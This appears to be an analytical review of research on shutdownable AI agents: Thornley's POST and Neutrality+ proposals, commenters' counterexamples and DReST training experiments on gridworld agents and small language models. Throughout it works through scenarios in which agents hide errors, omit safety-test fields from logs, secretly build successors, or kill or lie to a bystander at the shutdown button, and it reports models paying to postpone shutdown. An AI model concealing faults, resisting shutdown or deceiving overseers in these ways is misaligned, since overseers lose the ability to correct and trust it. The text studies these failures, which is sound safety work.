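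The argument works only if resisting shutdown makes the agent less able to pursue its goal. Thornley hypothesized in 2024 that some way of not resisting always timestep-dominates resisting, because an agent can't use the same time, energy or computing power for both resistance and its goal. The 2025 paper renames this condition Resisting Shutdown is Costly and claims only that it holds in almost all situations.

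### From POST to Neutrality+

Timestep Dominance often fails to settle a choice. Suppose the agent in the reporting example would get help from its overseer (x = 12), but writing the report takes 0.1 units of effort. Reporting is worth −0.1 if the button is pressed and 11.9 if it isn't, while concealing is worth 0 and 10. Concealing is better by 0.1 at the short length and reporting is better by 1.9 at the long one, so neither dominates.

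The 2024 post leaves such cases to a further principle that Thornley and a collaborator were still working out. One candidate was to maximise ordinary expected utility among the options that no other option dominates. Under that rule, a trivial effort would be enough in this case to undo the benefit of Timestep Dominance and bring back the incentive to deceive. Concealing has an expected utility of 9, and reporting has 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 11.9 = 4.7, so the agent would conceal the error to avoid a press.

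The 2025 paper, which replaces the post, avoids this result with a condition called Neutrality+. A neutral+ agent adds up an option's expected utility at each length, without weighting the lengths by how likely the option makes them, so it ignores the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. Reporting scores −0.1 + 11.9 = 11.8 and concealing scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent reports.

Thornley's derivation of Neutrality+, as the January 2026 version of the paper sets it out, has three stages:

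1. **From trajectories to lotteries.** POST and three further conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that leave the same lengths possible.
2. **Neutrality.** Thornley adds the principle from the ice cream shop, that an agent won't pay to shift probability between options if it has no preference between them. The result is Neutrality, a close relative of Timestep Dominance. In 2024, trainers were to instil Timestep Dominance separately, with POST making this easier. Now the corresponding condition follows from POST and other assumptions.
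3. **Neutrality+.** This last stage requires a common scale for utilities at different lengths, along with transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference) and a weak condition on how the agent treats mixtures of lotteries.

The common scale comes from a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Trainers give the agent a choice between two lotteries, each with an equal chance of a short and a long trajectory. One lottery pays an extra dollar if the trajectory is short, and the other if it is long. If the agent is indifferent, an extra dollar is worth the same to it at both lengths.

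The example in which writing the report lowers utility by 0.1 units illustrates the proof of the third stage. If each option is written as a pair of utilities, with the short length first, reporting is (−0.1, 11.9) and concealing is (0, 10). The proof uses a third option, (−0.2, 11.8), with both lengths equally likely. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers reporting to this option, because reporting is better at both lengths. Moving 0.5 units from the long length to the short one turns the third option into (0.3, 11.3), and the common scale makes the agent indifferent to this move. Neutrality also implies that the agent prefers (0.3, 11.3) to concealing, because it is better at both lengths. By transitivity, the agent prefers reporting to concealing.

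The trainers don't have to give every trajectory length the same weight. They could make the agent act as though an early shutdown were half as likely as a late one, or ten times as likely. The agent can't change the weights they choose. In the example, the agent reports if the short length has less than 19 times the weight of the long one.

Thornley compares a neutral+ agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. The agent doesn't need this false belief, because it can know exactly how to postpone a press of the shutdown button and still not care about doing so. According to the abstract of the July 2026 revision, Neutrality+ keeps agents shutdownable and allows them to be useful.

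### The reporting example, length by length

In the original reporting example, the agent first reports or conceals the error. The trajectory is then short if the overseer presses the button and long if the overseer lets the work continue. Assume that the short trajectory is worth 0 whether the agent reports or conceals the error, and that writing a report takes no effort.

| Version | Short: conceal / report | Long: conceal / report | Neutral+ agent |
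|---|---|---|---|
| No other effect (x = 10) | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | Has no preference |
| Costly checks (x = 9) | 0 / 0 | 10 / 9 | Conceals |
| Help (x = 12) | 0 / 0 | 10 / 12 | Reports |

In the last two versions, Timestep Dominance is enough to determine the choice. The results match those for utility indifference and causal indifference because Thornley's agent still gains 1 unit from avoiding the checks.

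When a report has no side effects, "no preference" in Thornley's framework means that the agent chooses at random, so it sometimes hides the error. Under the 2024 candidate rule, the agent would always hide it, because neither option dominates and hiding has the higher expected utility (9 versus 4).

As with utility indifference, the tie breaks in favour of silence if writing the report takes any effort at all.

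The condition that resisting shutdown is costly doesn't prevent an agent from withholding information. Thornley argues for the condition on the grounds that resistance uses resources, which is true of forging a log or blocking a button. But staying silent uses fewer resources than reporting, so the condition is false here if silence counts as resisting shutdown, and doesn't apply if it doesn't count. Thornley's argument still rules out elaborate lies told only to postpone shutdown, but withholding information is often the easiest way to keep an overseer misinformed.

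### When the short trajectories differ

Neutral+ agents can differ from utility-indifferent agents because they also care about what happens in trajectories that end early. Thornley counts this as an advantage over the proposals by Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents plan as if nobody would ever shut them down.

This can leave overseers better informed. A neutral+ agent that gives both lengths equal weight would write the handover notes that a utility-indifferent agent refused to write, because the notes add 5 units at the short length and subtract 0.1 at the long one. This assumes that the neutral+ agent's preferences between short trajectories take into account what people do with its work after it stops.

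The same assumption can also give the agent a new reason to conceal errors. Suppose the work it has already finished is worth 3 to it if the overseer presses the button for an unrelated reason, because someone else will use the work, but 0 if the overseer presses it because of the error, because they will throw the work away. Concealing the error is then worth 3 at the short length and 10 at the long one, for a total of 13. In the version with help, reporting the error is worth 0 and 12, for a total of 12. The agent therefore conceals the error, even though the overseer would have helped.

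A utility-indifferent agent would report in this case, because it ignores what happens after the shutdown button is pressed. The neutral+ agent wants its work to survive the shutdown, though it also isn't trying to avoid being shut down, and survival is more likely if the overseer doesn't know what is wrong with the work.

### A factory on top of the button

Thornley considers actions that interfere with shutdown but are taken for another purpose. For example, a misaligned agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of its only shutdown button. The agent uses no resources to resist shutdown, so no alternative does better at every trajectory length, and neutrality doesn't prevent it from building there.

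He regards this as accidental resistance and doesn't think it is a serious obstacle. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone. He proposes setting up several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block all of them by chance.

This remedy works less well when the agent interferes with the overseer's beliefs. Ten shutdown buttons in ten buildings protect against a badly placed factory, but not against an agent that hides a fault to avoid checks, because an overseer who doesn't know about the fault has no reason to press any of them. For that, the overseer would need independent sources of information about the work as well as independent buttons.

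Thornley also considers an agent that resists shutdown, finds itself still running later, and takes this as evidence about its abilities. It may conclude that it is powerful and can make more paperclips than it thought. In his example, allowing shutdown gives one paperclip at the short length and three at the long one, while resisting gives none at the short length and ten at the long one. Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent chooses. Neutrality+ with equal weights favours resisting, because the paperclips across the two lengths add up to ten rather than four.

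He gives several reasons not to worry much about such cases:

- An agent that allows shutdown and keeps running also gets good news, because it learns that people are willing to let it pursue its goals.
- Surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put few resources into resisting. In his numbers, this raises its chance of avoiding an early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.
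- The effect shrinks as the agent becomes surer of its own power and of how people will behave.
- People can make resistance more costly. They can train the agent to dislike it, even if the aversion is weak and patchy, or pledge to stop supporting or trading with agents that they catch resisting.

The second reason depends on the assumption that resistance achieves little when it uses few resources. This is plausible for physical resistance, but in the reporting example, staying silent uses no resources and lowers the chance of a press from 0.6 to 0.1.

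A pledge to penalize hidden errors could discourage concealment, but its effect would depend on how often the overseer discovers them. In the version with costly checks, the agent saves 1 unit by hiding its error. If the overseer later discovers one hidden error in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 units to deter hiding, which is more than the whole task is worth. The penalty would also have to apply only to hidden errors, because penalizing reported errors too would discourage reporting.

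### Will misbehaviour be easy to see?

Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless. He imagines an agent that can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and an agent that avoids an early shutdown makes another $100. For each trajectory length, stealing earns $1 more than working, so the agent steals.

The 2024 post argues that this recklessness is unavoidable if the agent cares only about how much money it makes at each timestep. The payoffs can be the same if "work" is replaced with "spend money on disabling the shutdown button" and "steal" with "ignore the button". An agent that works to avoid shutdown in the first case would therefore disable the button in the second.

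Recklessness can also make an agent more open. In the version of the reporting example that includes help, a neutral+ agent reports the error even if the overseer will press the button 99% of the time, because it prefers 12 to 10 in the remaining 1%.

Thornley's main safeguard depends on the agent misbehaving openly. Hiding something usually takes effort, and an agent that doesn't mind an early shutdown has no reason to make that effort. He illustrates this with an agent that wants to build a robot. Building it secretly costs $1 and leads to an immediate shutdown 1% of the time. Building it in plain view costs 50 cents and leads to an immediate shutdown 99% of the time. A neutral agent builds it in plain view. People can then shut the agent down and retrain it, for example by giving it a preference against stealing. They can repeat this as often as necessary, provided that the agent satisfies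 POST from the start. (Whether the agent might build new agents that resist shutdown is a separate problem, which the example of a hidden successor takes up below.)

The argument is strongest if discovery leads only to shutdown. The agent then loses nothing it cares about when people find out what it did, so even a small downside to hiding it deters the agent from doing so. One could extend this to most serious misbehaviour, because an overseer who finds a cooperative agent doing something terrible will usually just turn it off.

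But overseers often respond to ordinary faults by asking for more tests, reducing the agent's budget, taking back a permission or undoing some of the work, and then let the agent continue. Each of these responses can make the long trajectory worse for the agent, so it has a reason to give something up to hide the fault. The thieving agent in Thornley's example would hide the theft if people might otherwise return the money and leave the agent running. If it hides the theft well enough, nobody learns that it needs retraining.

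### Commitments made in advance

Neutral+ agents can also manage the news. In Thornley's example, good news makes an early shutdown likely, so the longest trajectories are mostly disappointing and are worth $2.50 on average. If the agent builds a robot in advance that will resist shutdown when the news is good, that average rises to $3.33. Short trajectories are worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if it is free.

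Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice, because the agent has to bind itself before the news arrives. Once the news has arrived, it faces the same choice as any other neutral agent and won't pay to resist shutdown. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, since short trajectories are then worth $1 and long ones $2.33. Thornley also thinks the cheapest way for an agent to bind itself will probably be easy for people to see. If it isn't easy to see, he expects the agent to make a fairly harmless commitment to shut itself down immediately unless it gets the very best news.

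Committing to what it will disclose can take an agent far fewer resources than a robot would. A policy of disclosure lowered the average value of unpressed work from 7 to about 5.85 in the earlier example, where U_N rates a shortcut highly but the overseer would object to it. A neutral+ agent would make the same calculation for its long trajectories. If it designs its own log format before starting work, it can leave out the field that would record skipped safety tests. This takes almost no effort, and an overseer who has never seen the field is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

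## Two counterexamples: the hidden successor and the bystander at the button

Thornley expects neutral agents to misbehave openly, because hiding takes effort and they gain nothing from a later shutdown. Two comments on his 2024 post, *The Shutdown Problem*, cast doubt on this. One describes an agent that obeys Timestep Dominance but still has a reason to work in secret. The other describes an agent that does well in training for POST but still has a reason to kill a person who might press its shutdown button.

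### Building a successor in secret

The agent in the first comment, Clippy, aims for as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It can build a successor that makes paperclips regardless of the consequences and has no shutdown button. It can either build this successor openly, using the quickest method, or build it in secret.

If people find out about the successor, they will fight it and shut Clippy down. Clippy doesn't mind being shut down, but a fight means fewer paperclips even if nobody presses Clippy's button, so Clippy is better off if people don't know about the successor.

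In this example, the short length is the case where people press the button before the successor is finished, and the long length is the case where they don't. Secrecy takes some effort, so Clippy makes one fewer paperclip at the short length.

| | Paperclips at the short length | Paperclips at the long length |
|---|---|---|
| Build openly | 2 | 50 |
| Build in secret | 1 | 90 |

Openness is better at the short trajectory length and secrecy is better at the long one, so neither dominates and Timestep Dominance permits secrecy. This comparison doesn't depend on the chance of a button press. Clippy gains from secrecy by some means other than preventing a press, and would have the same reason for it even if secrecy made a press more likely.

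The commenter says that avoiding shutdown will often be a side effect of tricking people or hiding things from them. This technically counts as Thornley's accidental resistance, like the factory built on top of the button, but the commenter doubts that "incidental" describes it well. The doubt seems justified, since Clippy hides the successor because of what people would do if they knew, while the factory's builder doesn't care what people know.

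The commenter offers the example as a worst case and accepts that its exact assumptions may be unrealistic. But if the guarantee fails here, it probably fails elsewhere too.

Neutrality+ makes the result worse because, with equal weights, it requires the agent to choose secrecy, which Timestep Dominance only allowed. Openness scores 2 + 50 = 52 and secrecy scores 1 + 90 = 91. Designers could prevent this by giving the short length more than 40 times the weight of the long one, but the agent would then be of little use for long projects. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. It invests if the weights are equal, but takes the $1 if the short length has more than twice the weight of the long one.

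### What a missing press would tell the agent

Thornley calls the example a nice point but replies that Clippy should also consider what it would learn. If Clippy builds the successor openly and nobody shuts Clippy down, people are probably more cooperative than it thought, and they may leave the successor alone too. Suppose this raises the value of openness at the long length from 50 to 95. Openness then gives 2 at the short length and 95 at the long length, while secrecy gives 1 and 90, so Timestep Dominance requires Clippy to build openly.

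In his 2025 paper, Thornley expects agents to be less certain of how people will behave than of their own abilities, so they could learn a lot from the button not being pressed. But he notes that such evidence matters less as an agent's estimates become firmer. This weakens his reply in Clippy's case, because an agent that knows its overseers well would conclude only that something odd had happened and would still expect a fight.

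The commenter replies that nobody knows why people would not press the button in such an unlikely case. They might approve of the successor, but they might also be asleep, or have pressed a button that didn't work. If the button had failed, they would presumably fight the successor by every other means they had, like the people in Taylor's example who turn to bombs.

Suppose openness is worth 50 at the long length if people fight the successor and 95 if they leave it alone. If they fight it in a share *f* of the cases where they don't press the button, openness is worth 95 − 45*f* on average. Openness dominates secrecy only if this average is at least 90, so people can fight the successor in at most 1/9 of those cases, or about 11%. Neutrality+ with equal weights raises this limit only slightly, to about 13%.

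Suppose Clippy builds openly in 1,000 runs, and people press the button in 990 of them. Those 990 runs, in which the overseers did their job, don't affect Clippy's choice. In the other ten, nobody presses the button. If people fight the successor in eight of those ten and leave it alone in two, *f* is 80%, openness is worth 59 at the long length, and Clippy prefers secrecy there. If they fight it in one and leave it alone in nine, openness is worth 90.5 and dominates.

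Better oversight could therefore make secrecy more attractive. An overseer who would never knowingly tolerate such a successor removes the cases that make openness worthwhile. In the remaining cases, either the overseer wanted to stop the agent and the button failed, or someone fought the successor without pressing the button.

### Whether people would fight without pressing

In a discussion of the 2025 paper, another commenter describes an agent that wants to build a factory where a person is standing. The agent might send a drone to kill the person, and build the drone secretly so that nobody takes it down. Thornley replies that secrecy would help only if there were a significant probability that people would take down the drone without shutting down the agent. He finds this implausible, because people who want to fight what an agent is doing will probably just shut it down if it isn't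 resisting shutdown.

They probably would, but a neutral agent ignores how likely that is. People fight without pressing in less than 1% of the 1,000 runs above, but those make up 80% of the runs in which nobody presses. The agent chooses based on how people behave when nobody presses, however rare those runs are.

Thornley's reply is more persuasive for the drone than for the successor. Shutting down the agent might also stop a drone that depends on it, so people who can press the button have little reason to do anything else. But a finished successor keeps running after someone shuts Clippy down, so people have to fight it whether or not they press Clippy's button. This makes a fight at the long length much easier to imagine.

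The definition of shutdown adds another case. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a specific signal, so that agents still protect themselves from other kinds of harm. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once, with a 50% chance of being hit, or wait for a gap. If a shutdown signal is certain to come at the fifth timestep, crossing is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits. But if people cut an agent's power without sending the signal, this counts as ordinary damage, which the agent has a reason to prevent, for example by hiding anything that would lead people to cut the power. Backup switches therefore need to send the signal too.

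Clippy's harmful goal and unstoppable successor raise the stakes, but an agent can benefit from secrecy without either. An agent with a harmless goal might hide a costly mistake from an overseer who would cut its budget, as in the version of the reporting example with costly checks. The Clippy example does require people who can obstruct the work without pressing the button, and an agent that expects them to. Without that obstruction, openness at the long length is worth 95 and dominates.

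### Making successors less of a danger

Thornley has a separate reason to think dangerous successors will be rare. The easiest way for an agent to make a new agent is to copy itself, and a perfect copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable successor that isn't neutral, the agent would have to change the copy's parameters, probably by training it. The agent would then face its own version of the alignment problem, and people could watch for such training.

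This makes an unstoppable successor less likely, but a neutral copy could still do harm. If it ran on a server nobody knew about, it wouldn't resist shutdown, but nobody would know to shut it down. The original agent would still gain from hiding the copy if people would otherwise interfere with its work.

*The Shutdown Problem* suggests training agents not to care about what happens after their own shutdown. Successors that resist shutdown behave differently from obedient ones mainly after people want to stop them, and by then the original agent will probably have been shut down too. An agent trained this way therefore has less reason to build a successor that resists. It still has a reason for secrecy, because people could fight the successor while Clippy was still running. If half of the paperclips at the long length came after Clippy's own shutdown, ignoring them would leave 25 for openness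 and 45 for secrecy.

The commenter who proposed Clippy also considers changing how people behave. People could promise that, with some small probability, they will never press the button and will let the agent do whatever it wants. If Clippy builds openly and is still running afterward, it is then probably in one of those cases, where people will leave the successor alone. With the numbers from the 1,000 runs, the promise would have to apply in about 6% of cases for openness to dominate. If unpressed cases were a thousand times rarer, about 0.006% would be enough.

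The commenter sees serious problems with this, apart from the danger of keeping the promise. It works only if humanity can coordinate on it and the agent gives great weight to a very unlikely case. But if people could arrange both, the commenter argues, there would be simpler ways to make AI safe. For example, they could train an AI to do what people would have wanted from it in an equally unlikely case, where humanity had agreed to fully solve alignment before building AI. The commenter doesn't believe this would work either, and expects Timestep Dominance to be hard to train for similar reasons.

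### Learning about cases that never happen

Clippy's choice depends on what it believes about people who see it misbehave and don't press the button. Thornley says that Timestep Dominance applies to the agent's own beliefs, and that trainers can be confident about some of them. To do well in training, for instance, an agent has to learn that resisting shutdown uses resources. But it doesn't have to learn how people behave after tolerating something outrageous because, as the commenter points out, such cases would never come up in training.

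Thornley replies that expected utility maximisers are in much the same position, because strictly speaking they also have to consider extremely unlikely cases, and in practice both kinds of agent can rely on rules of thumb. But an expected utility maximiser multiplies the value of each case by its probability, so a wrong belief about a one-in-a-million case usually changes very little. A neutral+ agent doesn't discount the long length for being unlikely, so the same wrong belief can reverse its choice.

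A rule of thumb might work better than Timestep Dominance. Thornley suggests that an agent could first learn not to sacrifice anything to change when shutdown comes. An agent applying this rule crudely might refuse to hide its successor, because it would have to give up a paperclip to do so and hiding the successor makes an early shutdown less likely. But Thornley expects an agent that reflects on the rule to replace it with Timestep Dominance, which permits the hiding. He says that Timestep Dominance keeps agents shutdownable at least where the unlikely cases are favourable, and agrees that it is unclear how often they will be.

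### The bystander at the button

In the training method from *The Shutdown Problem*, an agent goes through the same task several times, with its memory erased in between, and gets less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. Since it can't remember which lengths it has already chosen, its best strategy is to choose at random.

The commenter agrees that this makes the agent truly indifferent in a simple case. If the agent only names a number of steps to wait before a game starts, and the game is the same however long the wait, it has no reason to favour any number.

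But suppose the agent works on a complicated task and, at a fixed time, chooses whether to end the run or continue for ten more steps. The training rewards it for choosing at random at the start and then planning around that choice. For example, a run might be worth 10 if the agent has prepared for the right length and 4 if it hasn't. An agent that chooses at random at the start always prepares correctly and earns 10. One that prepares for a long run and chooses at random only at the button earns 7 on average. Both choose each length half the time, so the penalty for repetition affects them equally, and the training favours the agent that chooses at the start.

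Now a person stands beside the button and sometimes presses it at random. The commenter's agent kills him because he would upset its plans. In numbers, suppose he reverses the agent's choice 20% of the time, and removing him costs 0.5. An agent that has prepared for a long run then faces these payoffs:

| | If the run ends early | If the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 4 | 10 |
| Remove him | 3.5 | 9.5 |

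An agent that satisfied POST at every moment, and wouldn't give up anything to change its chances of a short or long run, would leave the bystander alone. It would have no preference between the two lengths, even after preparing for the long run, and removing him would make it worse off at both. The early planner, however, now wants the long run. It expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 if it leaves him alone and 9.5 if it removes him, so it removes him.

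A test could easily miss this. Thornley defines a lack of preference as sometimes choosing each option, and over many runs this agent ends half and continues the other half, so it would seem to lack a preference. To catch the problem, a tester would have to test the agent repeatedly from the same point partway through a run, after it had made its plan.

Removing the bystander can even satisfy Timestep Dominance if the agent judges whole plans before flipping its mental coin. Most runs of each length will then be ones that it planned to be that length. At each length, removing him is worth 9.5 on average, and leaving him alone is worth 8.8. This resembles managing the news, and Thornley's answer to that problem applies here too. An agent that reconsiders after making its plan will see the payoffs in the table and leave the bystander alone.

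However, Thornley also relies on agents sticking to their plans. Critics of incomplete preferences point to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave an agent paying for something it could have had for free. He replies that an agent can avoid them by making a plan and keeping to it. This would be dangerous if the agent also kept to a plan that involved removing the bystander.

### Misleading the bystander

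An agent in this position could also gain by lying, without killing anyone. If telling the bystander that the button was broken would keep him away, and lying reduced the agent's utility by only 0.1, its expected utility would be 9.9 instead of 9.5.

The same incentive affects what the agent tells its overseer. In the version of the reporting example where a report changes only the chance of a press, suppose again that a run is worth 10 if its length matches the agent's plan and 4 if it doesn't. An agent that has planned a long run expects 9.4 if it conceals the error and 6.4 if it reports it. An agent that has planned a short run expects 4.6 if it conceals the error and 7.6 if it reports it, so it reports the error to get the overseer to press the button. It would also gain by inventing an error if the overseer believed the report.

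Over many runs, the agent would report about half of its errors. An agent with no preference between reporting and concealing might do the same, so the overall reporting rate wouldn't distinguish them. Yet the early planner benefits from the button press, which POST was supposed to prevent.

Unlike the hidden successor example, the bystander example doesn't require a successor or an overseer who can obstruct the work without pressing the button. The agent's goal can also be harmless, as long as the agent benefits from preparing for a run of a particular length. However, the example is an objection to a way of training agents, and it doesn't apply to an agent that satisfies POST throughout each run.

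Thornley's work suggests two possible replies. One is that ordinary training teaches agents not to spend resources on things they don't care about. Thornley imagines an agent, sent to fetch coffee, that bribes a barista to raise its chance of getting one of two identical cups of coffee rather than the other. This wastes the user's money, so training would discourage it. But if the agent had already bought a lid that fitted only one of the cups, the bribe might be worth paying. An agent that has prepared to run for a long time is in a similar position.

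The other possible reply comes from Thornley's general answer to the worry that training might instil the wrong rule. Trainers can add situations in which the two rules lead to different behaviour, and reward the behaviour that fits POST. For example, they could put a bystander next to the button and penalise the agent for removing him. This should work fairly well for violence, which is easy to see. But to penalise a misleading remark, trainers would have to know that it was misleading and that the agent had made it to protect its plan.

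## What tests of trained agents show

Researchers have trained simple agents and small language models to satisfy POST, the condition that an agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. They tested whether these agents vary the length of their runs and whether they accept a loss to postpone shutdown. No agent in these experiments had an error to report or an overseer whose beliefs it could change.

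### A reward for varying the length of a run

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested a training reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) in a gridworld, a small maze of squares containing coins. In the main example, a run lasts four timesteps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

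The agent goes through the same maze many times in a series, without remembering its earlier runs. Collecting a coin of value c earns it

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

In this formula, i is the current run's position in the series, N is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. The most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length is m. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and was 0.9 in this experiment.

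Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. If we ignore the slightly lower weight on later coins, they earn 2/2 and 3/3. An agent that collects a coin worth 1 in a short run earns only 1/2, so it still has a reason to do well at whichever length it chooses.

The rest of the formula lowers the reward for repeating a length and raises it for switching. For an agent that always collects the best coin, the rewards are:

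| Earlier runs in the series | Reward for a short run | Reward for a long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One short | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Two short | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| One short, one long | 1 | 1 |

The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best strategy is to choose each length half the time. An agent that always chose the same length would earn only about 0.04 in the 64th and last run of each series. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over a series of more than one run gets the highest possible score on their two measures, Usefulness and Neutrality.

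### Usefulness and Neutrality

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × E[C | l] / max E[C | l].

The sum is over every run length l. P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, E[C | l] is the expected value of the coins it collects in a run of that length, and the maximum is the expected value the best policy would collect in a run of that length.

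Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, the measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. It shares its name with Thornley's condition that an agent won't give anything up to change when shutdown comes, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent meets that condition.

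In the example, an agent that always takes the long run and collects the coin worth 3 gets a Usefulness of 1 and a Neutrality of 0. An agent that chooses the length at random and then collects the best coin scores 1 on both, although its coin is worth 2.5 on average instead of 3.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Thornley and colleagues compared ten agents trained with DReST to ten "default" agents, which were rewarded with the plain value of each coin. They trained and tested each agent in the same maze. Cullen and colleagues then used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks in 976 gridworlds. Many of these gridworlds were rotated, mirrored or shifted copies of the same designs. They tested the networks in 200 gridworlds built from new designs.

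| Test | Training reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maze used in training | Default | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The maze used in training | DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| New mazes, PPO | Default | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| New mazes, PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New mazes, A2C | Default | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| New mazes, A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The agents' randomness carried over to new mazes, but imperfectly. An agent would get a Neutrality of 0.75 by choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time. Variety in training helped a lot. In a shorter experiment with PPO, agents trained on only 34 layouts scored 0.52 for Neutrality in new mazes, while agents trained on the full set scored 0.81.

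The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the available coins in new mazes than the default agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from memorising its training mazes.

Designers of real agents may not know the best possible score at each length, which they need to calculate m exactly. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division by m and varied how much reward one length gave relative to the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither length gave more than ten times as much reward as the other. That is a fairly loose standard, since an agent can score 0.5 while choosing the length with more reward 89% of the time. They argue that even a biased random choice is enough, because an agent that leaves the length partly to chance has no good reason to give up reward to change the odds.

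### Language models and the price of a later shutdown

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to train two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. On 500 questions about new kinds of task, Neutrality rose from 0.01 to above 0.99 for Qwen and from 0.71 to above 0.99 for Llama. Both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

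A harder test asked whether the models would pay to postpone shutdown, which their training had not covered. In one question, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor:

| | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 | 9 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 3 | 8 | 30% | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score changes the odds, while a neutral one leaves them alone because changing them loses it a point at each length. Across 500 questions of this kind, training lowered Qwen's average probability of changing the odds from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. For both models, changing the odds was the more likely answer to more than half of the questions before training and to fewer than 1% afterwards.

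These results are better evidence than the Neutrality scores, because a model that had only learned to answer at random would have ended up near 0.5. But the trained models look much safer under one way of counting than the other. Qwen would almost never pay to postpone shutdown if it always gave its most likely answer, but it would do so about 30% of the time if it chose answers according to their probabilities, as deployed language models often do.

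In an earlier experiment, Cullen and colleagues told a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, that it could "influence the human overseer" and thereby make a late shutdown more likely, but that it would then get fewer coins no matter when shutdown came. The model chose to do this 91% of the time after default training and 47% of the time after DReST. The 47% figure is hard to interpret because choosing between the two options at random would give about 50%.

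The question also leaves out how the influence works. The numbers would be the same whether the overseer was persuaded, threatened or misled. The model never has to decide what to tell the overseer, so the result measures its willingness to give something up for a later shutdown, not its honesty.

### How the controls resemble the reporting example

Cullen and colleagues ran control questions to check whether the eight-billion-parameter models had learned to avoid influencing shutdown only when doing so lowers their score, or to avoid influencing it at all. These questions are closer to the problem of concealment than the main test is, because they vary how influencing shutdown affects the model's score at each length, much as the versions of the reporting example vary how concealment affects the task.

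| Effect of influencing shutdown | Closest version of the reporting example | What a neutral agent does | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score at each length | Help (x = 12) | Doesn't influence shutdown | Usually doesn't |
| Leaves the scores unchanged | No other effect (x = 10) | Has no preference | Close to indifferent |
| Raises the score at each length | Costly checks (x = 9) | Influences shutdown | Favours influencing it |

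Qwen learned roughly the behaviour the theory recommends, including a willingness to influence shutdown when this also improves its score. If it treated concealment the same way, it would hide errors from an overseer who responds to reports with checks that lower its score. More successful training would make it hide them more consistently.

Llama learned a cruder rule and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at each length. This is a failure by the experiment's standard, but an agent with such a rule might be more honest in the version with costly checks, though only if it recognised that hiding an error affects shutdown. The experiment's questions include the connection to shutdown and the odds, while an agent writing a progress report would have to notice the connection unaided.

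### The cost of not seeking more time

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents perform worse when a longer run would do more good. He imagines a gridworld in which the agent can collect a second coin if it presses a button to extend its run. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand coins.

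He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that either way they would be better off not having paid their taxes. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that only tries to do well at each length ignores its ability to change the length.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning, and plan to test how well neutral agents do overall. Thornley and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent would have to prefer longer runs to maximise its total coins, and that such an agent might resist shutdown. They add Thornley's point that agents in the real world can only change the odds of each run length, so they won't pick a length at random.

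This answers the part of the objection about random choice, but the neutral agent still loses something by leaving the odds alone. In the question about the mayor's speech, it loses half a point on average. Thorstad's comparison with taxes therefore still applies to some extent, and the loss can be much larger when a long run is much more valuable than a short one. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown dangerously, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments don't establish how likely that is.

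People can reduce the loss by giving the agent more time themselves, but they need to know that more time would help. Suppose the agent drafting the speech could send the mayor's office an honest request for more time. Writing the request lowers the score by 0.1 points at each length but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 40% to 70%, so the expected score rises from 6.0 to 7.4. A neutral agent still doesn't send it, because it would score lower at each length. The office, which would gladly have agreed, then doesn't learn that the speech would benefit from more time. It could avoid this by asking for an estimate of that benefit as part of the task, so that providing one raises the agent's score.

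### Whether shutdown becomes one more obstacle

The commenter who described the secretly built drone also worries, in response to Thornley's 2025 paper, that an agent trained to complete long tasks will learn to get around obstacles, including people. The agent might come to treat shutdown as another obstacle and resist it for its own sake, even when resistance doesn't help with the task.

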